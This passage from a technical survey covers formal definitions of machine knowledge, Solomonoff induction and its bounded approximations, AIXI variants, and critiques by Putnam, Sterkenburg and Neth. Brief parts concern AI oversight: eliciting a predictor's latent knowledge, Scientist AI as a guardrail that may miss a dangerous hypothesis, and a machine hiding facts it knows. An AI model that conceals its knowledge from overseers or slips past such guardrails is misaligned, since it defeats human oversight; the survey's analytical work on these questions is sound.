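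No program can implement an observer that knows every logical consequence of its information. If the trace contained the text of a program, the observer would know whether that program halts. It would know this even without the trace, so the definition would attribute the same mathematical knowledge to every predictor. Comparing P(q | trace) with P(q) subtracts what the observer knew beforehand. This works for facts about burglars, but for mathematical facts the difference is always zero.

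The observer must also know how human words apply in worlds that the predictor might describe quite differently. Demski points out that one must therefore solve a translation problem before using the distribution to translate. He hopes a less than omniscient observer would be enough, but does not know how to specify the right amount of logical uncertainty.

He thinks level 3 can still be useful for safety even though it overestimates the predictor's knowledge. People worry about facts that the predictor knows and they don't, so a reporter that also reveals facts the predictor never worked out does no harm. Level 3 therefore works better as a generous upper limit than as a description of what the predictor knows. Demski's L-knowledge is narrower and includes only what a short and fast enough program can read off the trace. The Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, relies on an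 informal criterion.

### Machines that know all the consequences

Logicians start from what a machine would assert. In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander (2011) imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows in a language that contains arithmetic and a symbol K for "I know". The list might include both 1 + 1 = 2 and K(1 + 1 = 2). He identifies the machine with its list. A machine is truthful if nothing on its list is false, so a machine that lists nothing is truthful, while one that lists every sentence, including 0 ≠ 0, is not.

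For the general theory, Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, takes three axioms from the logician Timothy Carlson:

- **E1.** If φ is a logical truth, then K(φ).
- **E2.** If K(φ → ψ) and K(φ), then K(ψ).
- **E3.** If K(φ), then φ.

E1 and E2 together make the agent's knowledge closed under deduction, and E3 makes the agent truthful. An agent is mechanical if some program can list exactly the sentences the agent knows. In work on arithmetic, logicians usually also assume that the agent knows the axioms of knowledge and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

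Closure under deduction is a very strong assumption. The agent knows the prime factors of every number, however large, and whether White can force a win in chess, since a finite calculation settles that question once it is translated into arithmetic. No real machine knows all this. Alexander defends the idealisation as a simplification, arguing that the "distracting noise and arbitrariness" of real knowledge would otherwise hide its structure.

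A program can list what the agent knows, but no program can decide, for every sentence, whether the agent knows it. When a program halts, the record of its run is a finite proof of this, so the agent knows that it halts. The agent knows only true sentences, so it never knows that a program halts when the program runs forever. A program that could decide what the agent knows could therefore solve the halting problem. Someone watching the list can confirm that the agent knows a sentence once it appears, but if a sentence hasn't appeared, they may never find out whether it will.

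### Knowing one's own code

William Reinhardt wanted to find out what Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply about minds and machines. He proved that a machine cannot know which program it is if it also knows that it is truthful. *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2001) states the claim he ruled out as "I am a Turing machine, and I know which one".

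Alexander gives a short proof. Suppose that program number e lists everything the agent knows, that the agent knows this, and that it also knows every sentence of the form "if I know φ, then φ". Gödel's method produces a sentence G in arithmetic that is true exactly when program e never lists G. The agent can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose G is false. Then program e lists G.
2. I know exactly what program e lists, so I know G.
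3. Whatever I know is true, so G is true, which contradicts the supposition.
4. Therefore G is true.

The agent has proved G from things it knows. Its knowledge is closed under deduction, so it knows G, and program e lists G. But G is true only if program e never lists it, so G is false. This contradicts the fact that the agent proved G from true premises, so no agent can satisfy all the assumptions.

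A real machine could avoid the contradiction by never completing the proof. But the result requires much less than perfect closure under deduction. The proof takes only a few steps, so a machine that reasons even moderately well might find it.

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine can know that it is truthful and also know that it is some program, as long as it does not know which. The difference lies in the order of two symbols. Let Wₑ be the set of numbers that program e lists, and let φ(x) be any property of numbers. The claim that leads to a contradiction is

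∃e K ∀x (K(φ(x)) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ),

or "there is a program e that I know to list exactly the numbers for which I know φ". The weaker claim is

K ∃e ∀x (K(φ(x)) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ),

or "I know that there is such a program". In the same way, a detective can know that someone in the house is the thief before there is anyone whom she knows to be the thief.

Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture by showing that the weaker claim is consistent with all the axioms, including the agent's knowledge that it is truthful. Alexander (2013) explains in *Fast-collapsing theories* that the proof used deep results about infinite ordinals. Alexander's own approach in that paper starts with a truthful agent whose knowledge is "generic" in a technical sense, which allows the agent to know that it has some code. One can then teach the agent that it is truthful without making it assert anything false.

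A machine can also be defined so that it knows its exact code but not that it is truthful. Alexander (2013) constructs such a machine in *A machine that knows its own code*. For each number n, he writes a list of axioms that includes logic, arithmetic and the statement "I know exactly the statements that program n lists". A program can list all the consequences of these axioms, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that for some n, program n produces that same list. For that n, the machine's statement about itself is correct. The machine is also truthful, although it does not know this.

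Reinhardt's theorem allows some special cases. Aldini, Fano and Graziani define a machine that knows both its own code and its truthfulness in one specific case.

### A scale of infinite ordinals

An outside observer can know both a machine's code and that the machine is truthful, though the machine itself cannot know both. Alexander shows that such an observer always knows something the machine does not, and he uses this result to compare machines on a scale of ordinals, which are numbers that continue counting beyond the finite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many larger ones.

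Programs can serve as codes for ordinals. The program "End" stops without printing anything and stands for 0. The program "Print('End')" prints the text of the first program and stands for 1. A program that prints the text of "Print('End')" stands for 2. A program that loops forever, printing the codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω. A program that prints only the text of this looping program stands for ω + 1.

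Alexander defines the ordinal codes as the smallest set of programs that includes a program whenever everything it prints is in the set. This excludes any program that prints itself. A code's ordinal is the smallest ordinal larger than the ordinals of everything it prints. An agent knows a code if it knows that the code belongs to the set, and the agent's intelligence level is the smallest ordinal larger than the ordinals of all the codes it knows. An agent that knew only the codes for 0, 1 and 2 would be at level 3. One that knew a code for every finite number, but not the looping program, would be at level ω.

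No program can list exactly the ordinal codes. Suppose a program p did. Everything p prints would be an ordinal code, so p would be one too and would have to print itself. Its ordinal would then be larger than itself, which is impossible.

The set of ordinal codes is more complex than the set of halting programs, which a program can list. It lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Confirming that a program is an ordinal code requires ruling out every endless chain that starts from it and in which each program prints the next. No fixed pattern of "there is a number" and "for every number" can express this condition.

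Every truthful mechanical agent therefore misses some ordinal codes. One of them is a program that prints exactly the ordinal codes the agent knows. The agent cannot know that this program is an ordinal code, because otherwise the program would print itself. An observer who knows the agent's code can write the program. If the observer also knows that the agent is truthful, and knows the rule that a program is an ordinal code if everything it prints is one, it can conclude that the program is an ordinal code. The observer's level is then higher than the agent's. An agent that knew this rule, its own code and its own truthfulness would have a higher level than itself, which is another way to see why Reinhardt's combination is impossible.

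Alexander concludes that if a machine designs another machine, knows its code, and knows that its mathematical beliefs are true, then the new machine has a lower level than its designer. Levels are ordinals, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so a chain of such designs cannot continue forever. Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which each machine builds a more intelligent one. He allows for an exception in which two designers write separate parts of a machine and keep their code secret from each other.

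The conclusion depends heavily on the designer knowing that its creation is truthful. A designer that trains its successor on data may have the successor's complete code but no proof that its assertions are true, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The scale also measures only one ability. In a later paper, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) grants that a machine could be good at solving problems but poor at naming ordinals, and that a creation could be faster and more practical than its designer. He suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the measure.

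### Listing knowledge on command

To connect the theory to machines that act in the world, Alexander proposes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) knows a fact if and only if it would list that fact when commanded to spend eternity listing all the facts it knows. In Alexander's earlier version, someone gives the command and then cuts off all the machine's senses, so that it learns nothing new from outside. That command covers only statements about ordinal codes, the outputs of programs and what other agents know. It defines the machine's mathematical knowledge, not its knowledge of physical facts such as whether a pump is leaking.

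The machine may use any reasoning to reach such a statement. For example, it might recall that its mathematics professor said a certain infinite sequence of ordinals has a limit, decide that it trusts the professor, and list a code for the limit. The list would include the code but not the reasoning that led to it.

Alexander admits that some machines would misbehave. One might assert 1 = 0 or say nothing. Another might list A and "if A then B" but never list B. He applies his measure only to machines that behave well. But nobody can establish that a machine behaves well by watching it for a finite time, since a missing consequence might still appear and a false statement might come later. The definition also equates what a machine knows with what it would assert, so a machine that hid a fact it knew would count as not knowing it.

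| Definition of knowledge | Incomputable or idealised part | Role of that part |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between a region and the rest of the system, which Flint examines and rejects | Probabilities of all microscopic states | Input to the measure; repeated trials can estimate it for simple cases |
| Algorithmic mutual information | Kolmogorov complexities with and without the machine's memory | The measure is the difference between them |
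| Fixed description with unlimited independent outputs (Choi) | Conditional Kolmogorov complexity; a domain that grows forever | Decides which outputs count as independent; a proof can sometimes replace the computation |
| Inference from the whole execution trace (Demski's level 3) | An observer that knows every logical consequence | Decides what the predictor counts as knowing |
| Truthful knowledge closed under deduction (Carlson's axioms) | The complete set of consequences of what the agent knows | Simplifying assumption in theorems about what an agent can know of itself |
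| Ordinals whose codes the agent knows (Alexander) | The set of all ordinal codes, which no program can list | Scale for comparing agents |
| What an AGI would list on command (Alexander) | Unlimited time and a machine that behaves well | Connects a real machine to the logical theory |

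## The case for an incomputable ideal as a standard to approximate

Defenders of the Solomonoff predictor value it as a standard for perfect prediction, not as a program to run, and they expect practical methods to come closer to it as computers get faster. Solomonoff (2009) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Algorithmic Probability*. He calls a prediction method complete if it eventually finds every regularity that is useful for prediction. A complete method must be incomputable, because anyone can run a computable method and always write down the bit it considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never gets better at predicting it.

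Solomonoff concludes that incomputability is desirable, because any fixed computable method is certain to miss some patterns, however much data arrives. Someone who keeps searching through all possible models can get as close to the ideal prediction as they like, but they won't know when they have reached that point. Any fixed rule for ending the search makes the whole procedure computable and therefore incomplete again.

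### What a forecaster needs to know

Solomonoff grants that nobody can find out how far an approximation is from the ideal, but he thinks forecasters rarely need to. They need an estimate of how well their current model will do on new data, a way to search for better models, and a quick way to compare two models.

Cross-validation often provides the first. A forecaster with 1,000 days of weather records can fit a model to 900 of them and test it on the other 100. The error on those 100 days is a direct estimate of future error, but it is reliable only if the future resembles the records.

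Solomonoff compares models by adding the length of each model's description in bits to −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the data, and favours the model with the lower total. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 bits contains 700 zeros in no apparent order. A fair-coin model assigns the sequence probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so if its description takes 10 bits, its total is 1,010. A model that gives zero a probability of 70 per cent needs about 881 bits for the data and perhaps 30 for its description, for a total of 911. The second model's weight in the mixture is therefore 2⁹⁹ times as large. The ideal uses the shortest description of each model, which nobody can compute in general, but the margin here is so large that using a slightly longer description would not change the result.

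Solomonoff illustrates the search with a method from Andreas Stolcke's doctoral thesis for finding the grammar behind a set of strings. Given ab, aabb and aaabbb, the method starts with a grammar that lists all three. It then gives a name to any piece that occurs more than once, and merges two names whenever this shortens the total description. After a few steps, only two rules are left, which say that a string is either ab, or a, then another such string, then b. This grammar also predicts aaaabbbb, which was not in the data. Because the search takes the best available step each time, it can miss a shorter grammar, so Solomonoff suggests keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at every stage.

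Different universal machines give different predictions on short sequences. Solomonoff long considered this a weakness and tried to find a machine that everyone would have to accept. He eventually decided that he didn't need one, because choosing the machine is how a forecaster puts in what they know before seeing the data. He compares an objective choice to a physician who ignores their own experience and diagnoses entirely by the book. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting all relevant earlier knowledge in front of the data as if it were past observations, so that the sequence is long from the start and the choice of machine has less effect. Under either approach, forecasters with different machines or different background knowledge are approximating different ideals, so no single number measures every approximation.

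### Gold standards

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his predictor could be "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the phrase with examples from other fields. A computer could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but there are too many possible games to do this in practice. Programs instead search a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach, and one of them, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997. In chemistry, quantum electrodynamics could in principle predict almost any reaction, but the calculations are so long that chemists use simpler approximations.

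Unlike perfect prediction, perfect chess is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that this makes little practical difference, since people can use only feasible approximations in either case. They concede that useful approximations may be easier to find when the ideal is computable but requires too much computation. Chess players can test a program by playing against it, and forecasters can similarly compare two prediction programs by their losses on the same data, without knowing the ideal predictor's loss.

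An unreachable solution can also make a problem clearer. A character in Arbital's *Solomonoff induction: Intro Dialogue* contrasts Edgar Allan Poe, who was confused about how a machine could play chess, with Claude Shannon, who in 1950 understood how to do it with unlimited computation. A practical solution was still 47 years away, but after Shannon's work researchers knew what they were trying to approximate. For prediction, the Alignment Forum's page on *Solomonoff induction* explains that if a person's way of predicting is computable, Solomonoff's mixture contains a copy of it, so the regret bound applies to that person as well, though the constant might be enormous.

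Sterkenburg compares the gold standard to ideal epistemology, the study of norms of rationality that no real thinker could fully satisfy. The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends such norms as ideals that people can approximate. For example, a person's probabilities ought to be consistent with one another, though nobody can check every combination of their beliefs. Someone who gives rain a probability of 60 per cent and no rain 50 per cent can still use the norm to see that the total is ten points too high. The Solomonoff predictor gives less help of this kind, since a forecaster cannot compute how far a prediction is from the ideal one.

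### Which ideals a program can approach

The argument works only if the ideal is limit computable, which is Leike and Hutter's condition for a useful ideal. The Solomonoff predictor is limit computable, but AIXI with its original definition of value is not, for at least one mixture. Someone who built larger and larger computers to imitate that version of AIXI would have no reason to expect the computers' actions to converge to AIXI's, even after unlimited time.

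Some of the ideals used to define a particular machine's knowledge also meet this condition, and others do not. A program can list all the consequences of a list of axioms, so a reasoner that knows exactly those consequences is an approachable ideal. An observer that knows which programs halt is also approachable, since one can guess that a program never halts and change the guess if it does. But no program's guesses converge to the complete set of truths of arithmetic, or to Alexander's set of all ordinal codes. An ideal knower defined by either set could still appear in a theorem, but by Leike and Hutter's standard it would be useless as a target for engineers.

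An ideal that passes the test can still be hard to approach. If a program could compute how long the guesses take to come within any chosen distance of the answer, it could wait that long and read the answer off, and the ideal would be computable. So if an ideal is limit-computable but not computable, no program can give a waiting time that works in all cases.

Approximations to the Solomonoff predictor can be compared in one respect. Estimates of M(x), the probability of a whole sequence, only rise as computation continues, so the larger of two correct lower estimates is always closer to the true value. Solomonoff therefore advises forecasters to find the set of models with the greatest total weight in the time available. Two teams that use the same universal machine can compare how much weight they have found, although neither knows how much is missing. More weight does not guarantee a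 better forecast, because each forecast is a ratio of two such estimates and their errors may differ.

### Capping length and running time

The most direct approximation keeps the definition of the mixture but limits the programs in it. One lists all programs of at most l bits, runs each for a limited number of steps, adds up the weights of those that print the observed sequence x, and predicts the next bit from those programs. With l = 20 there are about two million programs, so running each for 1,000 steps takes about two billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

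A fixed limit on total running time would eventually stop every program, so it is better to limit the time per bit, for example to 1,000 steps. Every program on the list may also fail to match the sequence. Adding a fair-coin hypothesis guards against this, because it gives every finite sequence a positive probability.

The capped mixture keeps the regret bound relative to every program within its length and time limits. It has no such guarantee for patterns that need a longer or slower program, so it is not universally reliable. With l = 20, for example, it may do no better than chance on a sequence whose shortest program has 21 bits, and raising the limit by one bit roughly doubles the computation.

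In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff describes a series of increasingly powerful approximations, which he calls Resource Bounded Probability, and presents it as a general solution to the practical problem of induction. He notes that some of its properties are quite different from those of the ideal.

### Levin search

Equal time for every program is wasteful, since most programs are useless and some never halt. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that gives each candidate a share of the time in proportion to its prior probability. Solomonoff adapts it to look for predictive models as follows:

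1. Choose a small time budget T, such as the time for ten instructions.
2. Give each model of prior probability P a time limit of T × P in which to compute the probability it gives to the data.
3. Among the models that finish, record those for which the product of P and this probability is largest.
4. If none of them is good enough, double T and start again.

The prior probabilities add up to at most one, so a round with a time budget of T takes at most T. The budget doubles each round, so all the rounds together take at most about twice the last budget. If a good model has prior probability P and takes time t to build and test, the search reaches it in a round whose budget is at most 2t/P, so the total time is at most 4t/P.

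Suppose the model is a program of 20 bits, so P is 2⁻²⁰, and testing it takes 1,000 steps. The bound is then about 4.2 billion steps, or four seconds on a machine that does a billion steps a second. If the program has 40 bits, the bound is a million times larger, and the search may take 51 days.

The search covers the ideal's full range of hypotheses because it eventually tries every program. Nobody has to know beforehand which programs halt, since one that runs forever uses only its small share of each round. Unlike the ideal, the search does not average over all models. It returns only the good models it has found so far, and there may be a much better one it has not yet found.

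Solomonoff accepted that the simple version is practical only for very small problems, so he proposed changing the programming language after every success. Suppose a 40-bit program contains a 25-bit routine that the system already found while solving an easier problem. If the system stores the routine under a 5-bit name, the program shrinks to 20 bits, and the bound falls from 51 days back to four seconds. Solomonoff planned a long series of increasingly difficult problems, in which each solution would shorten later ones. Much then depends on who designs the series, and Solomonoff considered finding good training problems critical.

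### Priors that penalise running time

One can also put the cost of time into the measure of simplicity itself. Levin's complexity Kt, which Rathmanner and Hutter present as a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity, is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂ time(p) over all programs p that output x.

Doubling the running time adds one to the total, as does adding one bit to the program. A program of 50 bits that runs for 2³⁰ steps has a total of 80, so a program of 70 bits that prints the same string in 2⁵ steps is preferred, with a total of 75.

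Kt is computable because finding it requires running only a finite number of programs for a finite time. A program that contains x in full and prints it gives some total k, and any program with a lower total must have fewer than k bits and finish in fewer than 2^k steps. Searching for the shortest program of any speed has no such time limit and may take forever. But the time needed to compute Kt grows exponentially with k, so Kt is usually intractable. Kt also misses patterns that take very long to compute. If a 100-bit program needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to print a string of 1,000 bits, the string's Kt is about what it would be if the string had no pattern.

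A speed prior applies the same idea to prediction. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) analyses it and introduces a variant in which a program of length ℓ that needs t steps to print x contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t to the probability of x. The same proof still bounds the regret, but the regret relative to this program is now at most ℓ + log₂ t bits, and t grows as the sequence gets longer.

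The difference is small for a fast program. If a program takes n² steps to print n bits, the extra regret after a million observations is at most log₂ 10¹², or about 40 bits. For a program that takes 2ⁿ steps, the extra term is a million bits, one for each observation, and the bound is no better than the loss of a predictor that always assigns probability one half. The prior therefore keeps a version of the ideal's guarantee only for sources that are quick to compute. The paper proves that the new variant predicts sequences from any probability distribution that a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the sequence's length. The corresponding result for Schmidhuber's original version covers only deterministic sequences.

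These predictors are computable but far too slow to use. The known method for computing the new variant takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and the paper proves that no polynomial-time method exists. Penalising slow hypotheses makes the mixture computable but not fast, because adding up the programs' weights still requires running an enormous number of programs.

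### AIXI-tl

Hutter's AIXI-tl considers every program of at most l bits that chooses actions, and limits each one to t computation steps per action. It cannot compare the programs by AIXI's own estimate of their future reward, which is incomputable, so each program must output its own estimate along with each action.

A candidate could output a very high number for a terrible action. AIXI-tl therefore first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the candidates for which it finds a proof that their number never exceeds their true value in AIXI's mixture. Such proofs are possible even though the true value is incomputable, because a proof only has to show that the number is a lower bound. At each step, AIXI-tl runs the remaining candidates on the history so far and takes the action of the one with the highest number.

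Hutter proved that AIXI-tl does at least as well as any agent within the same limits on length, time and proof, when agents are compared by their provable estimates. AIXI-tl thus keeps a form of AIXI's optimality, but the result does not cover longer or slower agents, or good agents whose estimates have no proof of the permitted length. The proof requirement might exclude an agent that learned an excellent strategy by trial and error.

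Each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, in addition to the search for proofs. If t is a million steps and the computer does 10¹⁸ steps a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers, one action takes about 19 minutes with l = 50 and about 38,000 years with l = 80. Eighty bits is only ten characters of ordinary text, and a useful agent would presumably need a much longer program. AIXI-tl shows that a computable agent can have a guarantee like AIXI's, but like a chess program that follows every game to the end, it is too slow to use.

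### Monte Carlo AIXI

In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues described an agent they built to run on an ordinary computer. They replaced AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, and used random sampling to estimate future rewards instead of calculating them in full.

A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few. For example, a tree might predict a 1 with probability 90 per cent after a 0, 20 per cent after 01 and 50 per cent after 11. At each point, the tree either stops or looks one bit further back. Five tree shapes look back at most two bits, 458,330 look back at most five, and about 10¹⁸¹ look back at most ten.

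Rathmanner and Hutter single out context tree weighting, a method from data compression, because it computes the mixture over all these trees exactly without listing them. It stores counts of zeros and ones for each context, and calculates for each context s

P(s) = ½ × (probability of the data after s if the tree stops at s) + ½ × P(0s) × P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that look one bit further back. The first term covers the trees that stop at s, and the second covers all the trees that continue. At the maximum depth, only the first term remains, with its full weight. Each decision to stop or continue costs one bit, so simpler trees have higher weights. With a maximum depth of ten, a new observation changes only 11 contexts, although the result takes account of all 10¹⁸¹ trees.

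The mixture keeps exact Bayesian averaging, a preference for simplicity and a regret bound relative to every tree in the class, but it loses the ability to count or calculate. For example, a short program can print a sequence with one 1, then two 1s, then three, and so on, each group ending in a 0. But once the groups are longer than ten, a tree that sees only the last ten bits cannot tell where a group will end.

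To choose an action, the agent samples possible futures from the mixture, taking more samples for actions that have led to high rewards so far. As the number of samples grows, its estimates converge to the best value possible under its own model. Sampling therefore keeps AIXI's alternation between choosing actions and averaging over percepts, but the chosen action is no longer certain to be the best one.

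Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and other simple games. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. Against random play, scissors breaks even on average and loses to rock one time in three. Each loss is followed by a certain win, so on average one round in four is a certain win, and the best possible score is 0.25 points per round if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The agent started without the rules of any game and reached scores at or near the optimum on the small tasks. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when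 they are harmless.

These results show that the design works on problems whose patterns fit in a short context. They are weak evidence for the incomputable ideal, because the context trees and the sampling, both of which came from other fields, can explain the agent's success.

To widen the class of models, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter later designed an agent that lets a human operator add new models while it runs, and tested it on controlling simulated epidemics. Other recent work is theoretical. In 2025 Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, extended AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, so that several agents can model one another. In a paper that Sterkenburg cites, Wyeth and Hutter (2026) propose that the probability left unassigned by semi-measures could represent ignorance rather than the agent's chance of death.

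### Scientist AI

A current AI safety programme uses neural networks to pursue an ideal of the same kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. That year, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

The ideal behind the system is Bayesian. For a theory T and data D, the posterior probability is

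P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / P(D),

where the prior P(T) favours theories with short descriptions. To answer a question, the ideal system averages the answers of all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose that after an engine overheats, the theory that its coolant pump leaks has probability 0.7 and the theory that its temperature sensor is faulty has probability 0.3. If low coolant pressure has probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, the answer to "Is the pressure low?" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 per cent.

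This is close to Solomonoff's mixture, except that the theories also contain statements about causes such as leaks, so people can ask about these causes directly. The Solomonoff predictor does not allow this.

P(D) is difficult to compute because it requires a sum over all theories. Computing P(T) × P(D | T) for one theory is much easier, and this is enough to train a network. Bengio and colleagues discuss one method, generative flow networks, which build a theory piece by piece. Training adjusts the network to produce theories in proportion to their scores. If the leak theory scores 7 and the sensor theory scores 3, the network should produce the leak theory 70 per cent of the time. A second network can learn to answer questions directly, without listing the theories each time.

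If training reaches its exact optimum over all theories and questions, the network's answers are the posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues base much of their safety argument on this limit. At that optimum, the prior and the data fix every answer, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the person who asked. They also propose using the system as a guardrail for other AI systems, to block any of their actions whose probability of causing serious harm is above a set threshold.

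Neither property is guaranteed before the limit. Training checks only the theories that the network produces or that its developers supply. If a theory with a posterior probability of 30 per cent never comes up, the network may fit all the others perfectly and still be far too confident, and its training error may not reveal this. A guardrail built on the network could then approve an action that is dangerous only under the missing theory. More training and a wider search for theories should make such gaps rarer, but as with Levin search, nobody can tell from the results so far what is missing.

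Even the exact posterior can be wrong about the world. If the language for writing theories cannot express the true one, no amount of training will find it, and if two theories fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends only on the prior. Like Solomonoff's mixture, Scientist AI averages over explanations and favors short ones. It can also answer questions about hidden causes, which the mixture cannot, but it does not cover all programs, and until training is perfect it lacks the exact weights on which the guarantees depend.

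## The case that a bounded version loses the guarantee

Critics of the gold standard accept that some bounded versions of the Solomonoff predictor predict well, but they deny that the ideal explains why. The ideal is universally reliable, meaning that its predictions converge on every sequence a program could generate. No computable method has this property, however high its resource limits.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

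Hilary Putnam published the basic proof in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a formal logic of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg restates the argument using two conditions that a universal method should plausibly meet. It should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. Putnam showed that no method can meet both conditions.

Solomonoff's argument that a complete method must be incomputable uses the same construction. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor on the bits so far and write a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor's log loss is at least one bit on every observation.

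Laplace's rule is a simple example of such a predictor. After n observations, of which k were 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the program writes 0 whenever the two bits are equally likely, it starts as follows:

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Bit written | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
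| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The resulting sequence is 010101 and so on. Laplace's rule uses only the counts of 0s and 1s, so it never detects the alternation. After a million observations its total log loss is more than a million bits, while a predictor that knows the pattern has a loss of zero.

One can repair the rule by mixing it with the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with 0, and giving each a weight of one half. The new predictor gives the first bit a probability of 3/4 of being 0, so the program writes 1. This eliminates the alternating hypothesis, and from then on the predictor is Laplace's rule. The program next writes 0, then alternates starting with another 0, which gives 1001010101 and so on. Adding a hypothesis for this sequence would produce a third predictor, which fails on another sequence.

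Defenders can reply that natural data isn't designed to defeat a particular predictor. This is unconvincing for Laplace's rule, since alternating patterns are common. It is more convincing for a powerful predictor, because the program that defeats it has to run a copy of it at every step. Such programs probably arise mainly when someone wants to be unpredictable, as when a spammer tests each message on a copy of the spam filter. But the reply assumes that some computable patterns won't occur, and the ideal was attractive because it needed no such assumption.

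### Waiting for the limit

Sterkenburg questions whether limit computability puts the ideal within reach by asking what a forecaster would do with a program's successive estimates. Suppose she has to announce the chance of rain at six o'clock. Her program has so far given 62 per cent, then 71, then 55, and she must decide when to stop waiting for a new estimate.

She could announce the estimate once it has moved by less than one percentage point during the last billion steps, or at six o'clock if that has not happened by then. As Solomonoff acknowledged, any fixed rule of this kind makes the whole procedure computable, so Putnam's construction defeats it. If her decisions follow no computable rule, she is doing something no program can do, and computation can no longer reach the ideal.

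Tossing a coin to decide when to stop does not restore the guarantee. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that a program can simulate a randomised predictor to calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. The program can then output the bit that the predictor is less likely to predict, so the predictor does hardly better than guessing.

A defender could reply that people often use conclusions they may have to revise, as when a geologist publishes the age of a rock and corrects it ten years later. This reply works for questions without a deadline, because a limit-computable method eventually settles on the right answer. But a forecast has a deadline, and correcting it after the rain has fallen is no use. Each new observation also raises a new question, and the method's estimates for that question have yet to settle.

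### Every computable method counts as an approximation

Defenders also say that a bounded version is valuable because it is close to the ideal. Sterkenburg replies that every computable method approximates some Solomonoff predictor, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits. For example, a forecaster might become more confident of rain after every dry day. One can design a universal machine on which the single bit 0 is the code for this forecaster's method, while the code for every other method begins with a 1 and 1,000 bits of padding. This machine can still run every program, but a mixture limited to codes of at most 1,000 bits contains only this forecaster's method. As the limits grow, the mixture approaches a Solomonoff predictor.

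Sterkenburg concludes that it is meaningless to describe machine learning as progressing towards the ideal, because the description would fit whatever methods researchers had developed. He also finds little guidance in the advice to approximate the ideal, because there are infinitely many Solomonoff predictors and the theorem about universal reliability supports them all equally. Telling researchers to prefer simple hypotheses adds little, since any predictor can be said to prefer what is short in some code. The advice then amounts roughly to including as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He thinks researchers should instead examine the assumptions behind their methods and find out when those assumptions are appropriate.

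The best reply to the charge of meaninglessness is to fix the universal machine first, for example by choosing an ordinary programming language. We can then meaningfully ask which methods are good approximations at a given limit, but the reasons for choosing one language over another come from outside the theory. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an attempt by Markus Müller to find the natural machines mathematically. He let machines simulate one another at random, with probabilities that depend on the length of the translator each simulation needs, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

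### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff predictors built on different machines can disagree completely at first. After twenty 0s, one may predict a 0 and another a 1. Defenders reply that the disagreement fades if the data come from a computable distribution, because both predictors then converge to the true probabilities with probability one, and so to each other. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which they never agree, but the reply is sound for data with a computable source.

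The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders cannot combine this reply with the one about approximation, because the computable approximations may never converge to each other. Defenders offer these approximations when critics object that the ideal is incomputable, and appeal to convergence when critics object that it depends on the machine.

Suppose two forecasters use small mixtures that both include a fair coin. The first also includes a program that repeats 01, and the second a program that repeats 0110. If the data are 0110 repeated forever, the first forecaster rules out its repeating program at the third bit and gives every later bit a probability of one half, while the second becomes almost certain of each bit. Their predictions never converge, even though they see the same data. Forecasters who use computable approximations therefore have to accept that the choice of machine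 or limits may permanently affect their predictions. Guaranteeing convergence would require predictors that nobody can run.

The forecasters could agree on a common list of hypotheses. If both give every hypothesis on it a positive weight, their forecasts converge to each other on data from any source on the list. This solves the problem only for those sources. By Putnam's argument, a computable mixture cannot cover every computable sequence, so the forecasters need some reason to think that the list contains the true source.

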